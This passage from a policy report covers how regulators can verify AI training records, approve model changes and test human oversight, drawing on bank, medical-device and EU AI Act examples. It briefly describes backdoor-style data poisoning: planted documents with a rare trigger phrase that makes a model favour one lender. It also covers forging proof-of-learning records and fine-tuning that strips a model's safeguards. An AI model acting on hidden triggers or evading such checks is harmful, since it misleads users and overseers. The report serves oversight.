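| Data sources and rights | Origin, selection, original purpose | Source types, selection, rights to third-party data | Main datasets, top domains | Owners, licences, copyright |
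| Filtering and labelling | Methods, bias checks | Methods, bias checks | Steps relevant to legal rights | Whether and why |
| Code and settings | Description | Description | No | No |
| Compute | Resources used | Operations, days, chip-days | No | No |
| Checkpoints | No | No | No | No |
| Test results | Measures, logs, reports | Test data only | No | No |
| Sign-off | Signed test reports | No signature | No | No |

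The gap for the language model's test results is smaller than it looks, because the code's safety chapter separately requires documentation for the most advanced models.

### Fingerprints and proofs of training

A developer could alter its own records after the fact, but a *cryptographic hash* makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If a developer sends the regulator a hash of its dataset before training begins, it can keep the data secret, but an examiner who later checks the file against the hash will notice if it has been swapped.

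The developer can also combine the documents' hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one hash covers the whole collection. It can then prove that a particular document belonged to a collection of ten billion by revealing about 34 other hashes and none of the other documents. A copyright holder could therefore confirm that a work was included without seeing the rest of the data.

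The hash can show that the file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true or that the developer trained on them. The Model Documentation Form has a field for a hash, but only "where available", and a developer that runs its model as a service can enter a web address instead. A web address doesn't identify a particular version of the model, since the company can change the model behind it.

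A signed provenance record goes further by linking the hashes of the data, the code and the finished model. *AIBoMGen* describes a system in which the training platform makes and signs this record, so the developer can't edit it unnoticed. This works well when someone else owns the platform, but a company that trains in its own data centre would be signing its own record.

Researchers have also tried to prove directly that a given model came from given data. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that the developer save checkpoints during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A checker reruns some of these stretches and tests whether each ends close to the next checkpoint. The checker can't require an exact match because chips round numbers differently. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues showed that a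 dishonest developer could fake such a proof with far less computation than honest training, by adjusting data until they seemed to lead to the desired model. Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took even less computation in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), and concluded that a provably secure version would need a better theory of how training works.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes another way to check a developer's claims about its training data. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well. If a developer says it used a batch of documents just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict them better than similar documents it hasn't seen. The paper's methods caught all the forgeries known at the time, but could miss small additions to the data,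 which may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

Cryptography can prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset without revealing the model or the data, but generating the proof is slow. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, using a model with 10 million parameters, one hundred-thousandth the size of the hypothetical language model. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

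Reruns take much less computing, but still a lot. Repeating 1% of the hypothetical training run would occupy the same 20,000 chips for a day and a half. Few regulators own such machines, so they would have to borrow the developer's and check that nobody had tampered with them. Even so, a regulator could reasonably demand hashes before training, checkpoints on a schedule and reruns of stretches that it picks at random. A determined developer might still cheat, but it would have to plan the fraud before training rather than falsify records after a complaint.

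### What developers disclose now

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, partly because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

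Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, about five times as high as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. Some of the difference may be because business customers can refuse to buy if they don't get answers.

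A low score doesn't mean a company lacks the records, because the index covers only public information. A developer could submit a complete form to the AI Office without publishing anything.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five of the public training data summaries that the EU requires. Four passed, and Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, got the highest marks. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, the review had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the requirement had applied since August 2025. If small research teams can write a good summary, the work involved is a poor excuse for a company with thousands of engineers. Fear of copyright lawsuits is a more plausible explanation.

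At that point the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. The AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If information about the training data for these older models no longer exists, or would take disproportionate effort to find, the developer may say so and justify the gap.

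The first disclosures under AB 2013 were vague. According to Orr, OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which would describe almost any large language model. Academics had promoted data disclosures as something like nutrition facts for AI (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026), but OpenAI's notice is much less specific than a food label. xAI is challenging the law in court.

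### What training records reveal about behaviour

A developer might object that regulators care about what a model does, and that training records are little help in predicting it. This objection is strong for language models. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 100,000 years to read 17 trillion tokens, and still couldn't predict how the model would answer a question about mortgages.

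Reading the training data can also mislead an examiner. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the original model came to prefer owls too after they trained it on those numbers. An examiner who read every number in the dataset would have found nothing about owls. With a record of which model wrote the numbers, the examiner could have examined that model. The EU's public summary requires developers to name or describe the models that produced their synthetic data.

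Records are most useful where the tests share a fault with the training data. If the training data included the exam questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. An examiner with the dataset can check by searching for the questions. Records also help an examiner find rare behaviour. Suppose someone has planted documents that make a model recommend one lender whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A record that traces those documents to an unknown website gives the examiner a reason to look at them, although the examiner would still have to suspect something.

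The loan-scoring model has a simpler version of the same problem. A bank only knows whether people repay if it lends to them. If it refused nearly all self-employed applicants for ten years, its repayment records contain almost none of them, and neither does the test set drawn from those records. The model could pass every test and still be wrong about the self-employed. Article 10 requires the bank to identify such gaps in its data and say how it can address them. A regulator can then ask for a test that fills the gap. For example, the bank could approve a small random sample of self-employed applicants whom the model would refuse, and see how many repay.

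## What evidence of changes a regulator could demand

If the bank's trial loans to self-employed applicants go well, the bank will want to retrain its model on the results. Once the bank uses the retrained model to decide applications, the regulator's evidence will describe the old one. So besides the original training file, the regulator needs to know what the bank changed later, why, and who agreed to it.

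### How an approved system changes

Retraining can change decisions even if the bank keeps the same code and inputs. Under the invented loan formula from earlier, an applicant with an income of €65,000 and one missed payment scores 600, the pass mark, and gets the loan. If newer loan records lead the training program to raise the penalty for a missed payment from 30 points to 45, she scores 585 and the bank refuses her.

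A system built on a language model can change without any change to the model's parameters. The bank might add an instruction to be careful with irregular income, which could lead the system to reject freelancers. It might also connect the model to a web search, so that the model starts to read about applicants online. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and can affect answers on subjects absent from the new training data. The supplier can also replace the model behind its service, which changes the bank's system without any action by the bank.

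Sometimes the applicants change while the model stays the same, which is known as *drift*. Suppose wages, prices and the loans people ask for all rise by 10%. Someone who earned €46,000 now earns €50,600, which is enough to pass if she has a clean record, though she is no better able to repay. A list of the bank's own changes would not show this, so a regulator also needs monitoring results.

### What a complete change record contains

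The table shows what the bank might record when it releases a retrained loan model.

| Entry | Example | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.3, replacing 4.2, with a hash of each file | Whether the files in use match the hashes |
| Reason | Too few self-employed borrowers in the old data | Whether somebody raised the problem before the work began |
| Risk assessment | Approval rates may shift for other groups | Whether the tests cover the listed risks |
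| Tests before and after | Both versions score the same 20,000 past applications | Whether a rerun gives the same results |
| Approver | Head of credit risk, with date | Whether approval came before release, and whether this person has ever refused one |
| Staged release | 5% of applications for two weeks, then all | Whether the logs show those shares and dates |
| Reversal | 4.2 stays installed, with conditions for returning to it | Whether staff can switch back in a rehearsal |

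The version number has to cover the whole system. For a mortgage chatbot, that means the supplier's exact model version, the bank's instructions, the connected tools, the filters and the settings. If the bank numbers only the model, it could rewrite the instructions every week and still appear to be running the version it tested.

Both versions of the model should score the same applications, because otherwise the comparison mixes changes in the model with changes in who applied. If 500 people from some group apply each month, chance alone will typically move their approval rate by about 3 percentage points from one month to the next, so a 4-point fall between March and April might be due to chance. If the approval rate falls by 4 points when both versions score the same applications, the change in the model caused the fall.

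A staged release reveals some problems much sooner than others. Approval rates and complaints show up within days, but borrowers may take a year or more to default, so two good weeks are weak evidence that the new model picks better borrowers.

Restoring the old version also doesn't undo the new version's decisions. The bank needs a log of which version decided each application so that it can find the people a faulty version refused and reconsider their applications. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank can restore the old version only while the supplier keeps it running, so the contract should specify how long that will be.

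### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed system for approving changes before they happen. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes can require another submission. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to cover planned changes in a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

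The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps them. The first describes each planned change, such as retraining on new scans, and states whether people or software will carry it out and whether every device will get the same update. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and informing users, with pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks. According to the 2024 text, the manufacturer should also say whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

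Under the protocol, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because small declines can add up. If each update were allowed to miss 1% more emergencies than the one before, the tenth could miss about 10% more than the original without any update failing the comparison with its predecessor.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that meets both conditions without a new submission. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. That could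 be very useful, but the plan contains no test for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before marketing this ability.

A manufacturer can also fall outside its plan by changing the method. In the FDA's ventilator example, a company retrains its software for a purpose the plan covers but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the plan's, so it too needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

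The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for identifying patients with the disease and patients without it. The developers kept the test patients out of the training data and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular subgroups.

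Most manufacturers don't use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, of which the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years combined, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 that the other study found in 2024.

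The public records may explain part of the disagreement. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the researchers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and the device's summary. They also found that the summaries left out continuous monitoring and the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The plans may include both, but doctors who rely on the published summaries can't tell whether they do.

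Nobody knows yet how well a change plan would work for a language model. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device using generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices and monitor them after sale. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

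### A change plan for a lender

A financial regulator could borrow the FDA's format, for example by letting a lender retrain its loan model at any time on two conditions. The new version must correctly predict repayment for at least 85% of a fixed set of past borrowers. No group's approval rate on a fixed set of past applications may differ by more than 2 percentage points from its rate under the version the regulator approved.

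| Test | Limit | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Approval rate, under 30 | 39% to 43% | 41% | 37% |
| Approval rate, 30 and over | 44% to 48% | 46% | 46% |

The new version is more accurate, but it lowers the approval rate for applicants under 30 by 4 percentage points. If 5,000 of them apply each year, about 200 fewer will get a loan. The lender therefore can't release it under the plan and needs a new assessment.

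A new version can fail the test without discriminating. An assessor would start with the young applicants whose result changed, and alter one input at a time to find what caused the change. If the model penalises people for having several recent loans, and repayment records confirm that such people default more often, the lender could make a case for the change. If the model instead penalises people for having a prepaid phone, which may mostly be a sign of being young, the lender might have to remove that input and retrain the model.

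A limit on change can catch a problem that a limit on the gap between groups would miss. Under the 80% rule from US employment law, an examiner would divide 37 by 46 and get 0.804, which passes. The approved version's ratio was 0.89, so the gap has widened a lot even though the ratio is still above 0.8.

The plan also has to specify which version each update is compared with. If the lender only had to compare each version with the one before, it could lower the rate for young applicants from 41% to 39.5%, then to 38%, then to 36.5%, and pass every time. If it had to compare each version with the approved one, the second update would fail.

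A drawback of the 2-point limit is that it applies in both directions. If a lender discovers it has been treating young applicants unfairly and trains a version that approves 45% of them, that version would also need a fresh assessment. A sudden rise deserves review, since it could also mean that the lender is making loans people can't repay. But a lender that expects to make such a correction can include it in the plan, with separate limits and tests.

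### Bank supervision in the United States and Canada

US bank supervisors publish guidance on how banks should manage their models, rather than approving plans like this one. From 2011 to 2026, the main document was SR 11-7, which called on banks to log every change to a model's code and let only approved people make changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text.

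The new guidance still describes testing a model before its first use and monitoring it afterwards. It also keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. How often a bank retests a model depends partly on how often and how much the bank changes it. But the guidance doesn't list what a change record should contain. It is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

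It also says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if a bank's poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe banking practice. An examiner who finds no record of why approvals for young applicants fell from 41% to 37% would have to connect the missing record to such a violation or practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It covers a bank's boosted-tree loan model but not a language model that reads applications, even though the language model can change in more ways and without the bank's involvement. The bank must work out suitable controls for the language model under its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of such systems. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997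 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers and includes AI models of every kind. Its expectations rise with the risk a model poses. A change to a model's algorithm or parameters, a new data source, or drift beyond a set threshold should prompt a review by people who did not develop the model.

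OSFI's *Guideline E-23* calls for much of what the change record above contains. A bank should explain why it needs the change and keep an inventory that lists the model's version, release date, reviewer, approver, data sources, approved uses, known limitations, and the dates of the last and next reviews. It should also keep retired models for a time, as a fallback or for comparison. In the accompanying letter, OSFI adds that banks should get approval before they implement a change, and accepts running the old and new models in parallel as a good way to manage the switch.

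Under these rules, retraining alone would trigger an independent review of the lender's new version. The approver could still accept it despite a known weakness if the lender compensates for the weakness or can justify using the version. OSFI sets no limit on how far approval rates may move. It expects the bank to choose its own thresholds, so a regulator has to ask both how the bank chose them and whether it kept to them.

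Banks asked OSFI how they could get approval for a model that keeps changing as it learns. OSFI answered that they should set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. The banks also asked for a grace period to test suppliers' updates after installing them, since they may have little control over the timing. OSFI refused, although a bank may have an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before testing is complete. OSFI also made no allowance for suppliers who won't share documents. A bank that relies on another company's language model therefore has a strong reason to insist on advance notice of updates or the right to stay on a fixed version.

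### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

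That looks like the American change plan, but the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before it takes effect, whereas a European bank writes the plan for its loan-scoring model and then does its own assessment of the model.

The bank would also be the first to judge whether the fall from 41% to 37% is a substantial change. The fall is outside the plan, but that alone doesn't make it substantial. The bank could argue that the new version still meets every requirement, since neither the Act nor any harmonised standard limits how far approval rates may move. If the system was in service before December 2027, the bank has a further reason to call a change minor, because a significant change to the system's design would bring it under the high-risk requirements for the first time.

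An authority should therefore ask for the bank's reasons and test results whenever the bank decides that a change is *not* substantial. Annex IV provides a legal basis for asking, because it requires the technical documentation to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

A change of purpose is easier to spot. If a bank takes a language model sold for answering customers' questions and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank becomes the *provider* of a high-risk system under the Act, so it takes on the developer's duties.

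The Commission uses a different test to decide when somebody who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of that model. Its guidelines set the line at one third of the computing power that went into the original. For the hypothetical language model that took 10^26 operations to train, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. Suppose the bank fine-tunes it on 10,000 customer-service transcripts with 2,000 tokens each:

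6 × 10^12 parameters × 2 × 10^7 tokens = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

The bank would need about 280,000 times as much computation to reach the line. If it can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the line under the guidelines is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, such as the 10^25 operations for systemic risk. A company that crosses the line takes on duties only for its modification.

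This compute test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model they didn't build. But the amount of compute used for a change is a poor guide to its effect. A short fine-tuning run can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and 10,000 transcripts could be enough to change the advice that mortgage customers get. An authority can use the compute figure to decide who must document the model, but it needs before-and-after tests to find out what the change did.

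### Models that change every few weeks

Developers of frontier models may release updates every few weeks, and can change the instructions, filters and tools around a model even more often. California requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It leaves large developers to explain how they decide what counts as substantially modified, as does the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

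A regulator can hold developers to the criteria they publish, which gives developers a reason to keep those criteria vague. For example, "a material increase in capability" is much more open to dispute than "a rise of 5 percentage points on any of our tests for cyberattack skills". A legislature that lets developers choose their own criteria could at least require them to be specific enough for an outsider to apply.

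Compute alone would be a bad criterion here too, because a model can become more dangerous without further training if its developer lets it run code or removes a filter. Useful criteria would include new tools and permissions, weaker safeguards and better results on dangerous tasks. As in the lender's plan, changes should also be measured from the last version the developer fully assessed, so that a series of small updates can't add up to a large one unnoticed.

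Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice already agree to update their safety report when further training or new tools materially change what a model can do. For their most capable models, they also agree to regular updates, generally at least every six months.

Some safety tests take weeks of expert work, so a developer can't repeat all of them for every update. It can run automated tests on each release and do a full assessment when a result crosses a set threshold or a fixed period has passed. An update could still introduce a danger that only the slower tests would find.

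### Fixes that cannot wait

Review can delay changes that make a system safer. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by surgeons, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from reaching patients. If a bank's chatbot starts revealing customers' account details, the bank can't leave the chatbot running during a three-week review.

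Delaying a fix for review can do much more harm than releasing it hastily. Suppose a fault causes a loan model to wrongly refuse 20 people a day. A 30-day review would lead to 600 wrong refusals. Now suppose an immediate fix has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and causing 100 wrong refusals a day, and that monitoring would catch this in five days. The expected harm from the immediate fix is 50 wrong refusals, so the bank should release it at once. If the original fault affected only one person a day, waiting would be better because the review would lead to only 30 wrong refusals.

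The calculation depends on how quickly the bank notices mistakes. If it took two months to notice that the fix had gone wrong, the expected harm would be 600 refusals, and the bank would gain nothing by hurrying. A regulator can reasonably allow faster changes to companies that can show they found past mistakes quickly.

The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before testing is complete, and suggests that the bank tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A rule for emergency fixes could work similarly. When making a fix, the company would record the reason and who approved it. It would then run the most important tests within a few days, and finish the full review by a fixed date or reverse the change.

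The quickest fix is often the easiest to justify. If a chatbot is leaking customer data, disconnecting it from the customer database stops the leak and changes its behaviour only by removing a feature. Returning to an earlier version is nearly as easy to justify, because the tests already exist, provided that version doesn't have the same fault. A newly trained model or a new filter needs more evidence, even if it is meant to improve safety. For example, a filter that blocks messages mentioning a country linked to fraud might also block honest customers who were born there.

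Change plans can shorten the wait for routine improvements, but their low numbers at the FDA suggest that they don't suit everyone. Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified, according to Eglovitch. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to describe specific changes long before it makes them. This would be even harder for a language model's developer, because it can't know months ahead which faults it will have to fix. It could, however, agree in advance on the tests that every fix must pass.

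Companies might call ordinary updates emergencies to avoid a review. Change records would help a regulator detect this by showing how many releases each company labelled as emergencies and how many of those later failed their tests. If a developer labelled 40 of its 50 releases in a year as emergencies, the regulator should ask why the developer's normal testing keeps missing faults.

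## What would show that people can supervise and stop a system

Disconnecting a leaking chatbot from a bank's customer database may take only a few minutes, but someone first has to notice the leak, know how to disconnect the chatbot and have permission to do it. A regulator learns more by dividing governability into parts and asking for a record and a demonstration of each than by asking for the bank's oversight policy, because almost any bank can write a good policy.

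| What the bank needs | Record | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | Name, training, written power to overrule or suspend the system | The person explains a refusal and says what would make them doubt it |
| Limits on the system | Permitted actions and amounts | The system tries to approve a loan above its limit and fails |
| Logs | Every decision and every human intervention | An examiner reconstructs ten past decisions |
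| Alarms | Thresholds, and who receives each alert | A simulated fault reaches the right person in time |
| A way to stop | Procedure and results of past drills | Staff halt the system while the examiner times them |
| A fallback | Staffing plan | Staff handle a day's applications without the system |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show that the head of credit risk is in charge of the loan model, but not what would make that person step in or whether they ever have.

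### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret and overrule its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. Developers must help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

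Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the developer and the authorities. A bank that builds its own loan-scoring model has both the developer's and the user's duties from December 2027.

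Neither article specifies how much training an overseer needs, how many applications one person may review in an hour, or how fast the stop button must work, and neither explicitly requires anyone to test the button. The one precise rule is that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule.

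*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer could plausibly meet its share with a clear warning and some training material. Those would make a loan officer aware of the bias without showing that the officer can resist it.

The logging rules are similarly open-ended. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its daily operation. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. A bank could therefore argue that its loan-scoring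 log doesn't need to name the officer who reviewed a score.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are not enough where people and AI work together. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. A log might show that the model recommended a refusal at 10:02 and that the bank sent the letter at 10:03, but not whether the officer opened the file.

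Developers must keep logs for at least six months under Article 19, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for lending, because many borrowers default later than that. Banks covered by EU rules on financial institutions' internal governance must also keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

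Both articles cover only logs that the organisation controls. If a bank's chatbot runs on a supplier's servers, the bank may never receive part of the log, so it needs a contract that gives it access. Article 26 also treats a bank as meeting the general duty to monitor its system if it follows the governance rules in financial services law. An AI authority may therefore have to work from evidence the bank prepared for its financial supervisor.

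### Whether reviewers catch errors

The Act relies on competent people to notice when a system is wrong. Experiments suggest they often don't, especially when the error looks like a normal answer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt very confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it, so a log of their clicks could have made them look like diligent reviewers.

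More information on the screen doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browses the web. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and a family's savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve.

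The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but they give a regulator little reason to accept a better display as proof of better oversight.

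Experts make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. A real product would probably be wrong less often, and the experiment doesn't show whether people catch rare errors more or less easily.

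Some evidence supports the Act's emphasis on training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists in which more training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The trainees read written case descriptions instead of images, though, and with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller.

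Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also says that adding explanations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A loan officer who reads a fluent reason for a refusal may therefore check the refusal less carefully.

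Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Loan officers might do better than study participants because they have to answer for bad loans, or worse because they have 80 files to finish by five o'clock. A regulator can't tell from these studies how good a particular bank's reviewers are, so the bank has to measure their performance.

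### When a signature counts as evidence

A reviewer's signature identifies someone who can answer for the decision, provided that person has real power over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called *tracing*, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who signs every monthly report but can't understand or change the model doesn't meet this condition.

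The rate at which a bank officer agrees with a model doesn't by itself show that the officer checks its recommendations, though banks might offer it as evidence. Agreement 99% of the time could mean that the model is very good or that the officer approves every recommendation. A high rate of overruling is also ambiguous, because the officer may be overruling correct recommendations.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, counting the risks that human intervention introduces. Suppose a bank's model gets 40 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a reviewing officer catches 70% of these errors, leaving 12. If the officer also wrongly overrules 1% of the 960 correct recommendations, that adds about 10 errors, for a total of 22, so the review is worth having. If the officer wrongly overrules 3%, that adds about 29, for a total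 of 41, which is slightly worse than having no review.

A bank can measure both rates by mixing invented applications into the officers' normal work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. The officers should know about the test, but not which applications are invented. The wrong recommendations need to include subtle errors, since people are much better at catching obvious ones. An outsider should choose at least some of the wrong recommendations, because a bank that writes its own test can make it easy.

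The bank could also have officers record their own decision on some real applications before they see the model's. If officers approve 30% of the applications the model recommends refusing, but only 5% once they have seen that recommendation, it is probably influencing them a lot, and their signatures are not independent opinions. The difference doesn't show whether the officers or the model are right.

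I would accept a reviewer's signature as evidence that they checked the case only if the bank can also show how often they catch planted errors, how many cases they handle a day and what information they had on screen. Without that evidence, a regulator should treat the signature only as proof that someone took responsibility.

### Alarms, stopping and carrying on without the system

One of the best ways to help reviewers is to make more failures visible. The bank could set an alarm to go off when the daily approval rate falls by more than 5 percentage points, or when the model receives applications with missing incomes. It should record every alert and the response to it. If staff dismissed 198 of last month's 200 alerts without opening them, the alarm is doing little to help them supervise the model, whatever its threshold.

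A stop drill should time how long it takes to stop a system's decisions from taking effect, which may be longer than it takes to stop the model. For example, staff might switch off a loan model at 10:05, five minutes after an alarm. If the mailing system already holds 300 faulty refusal letters and sends them at noon, the applicants will still receive them. The drill should therefore follow an application through every connected system.

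What counts as a "safe state" also depends on what the system does. Loan applications can usually wait a day, but a hospital can't simply switch off software that warns of unstable patients. Somebody has to take over the monitoring before the software stops or as soon as it does.

The fallback depends on having enough staff to do the work without the system. If a bank receives 600 applications a day and has ten officers who can each assess 20 without the model, they can handle 200 a day. The backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 1,200 after three days. The bank's managers will then be under pressure to switch the model back on before anyone has found the fault. A bank that has let its experienced underwriters go may be unable to keep the model off, even if its stop button works.

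A bank that builds a chatbot on a large language model hosted by a supplier can disconnect the chatbot, but only the supplier can stop the model for every customer. The bank should be able to show in a drill that it can disconnect the chatbot without the supplier's help.

### Staged oversight in Utah

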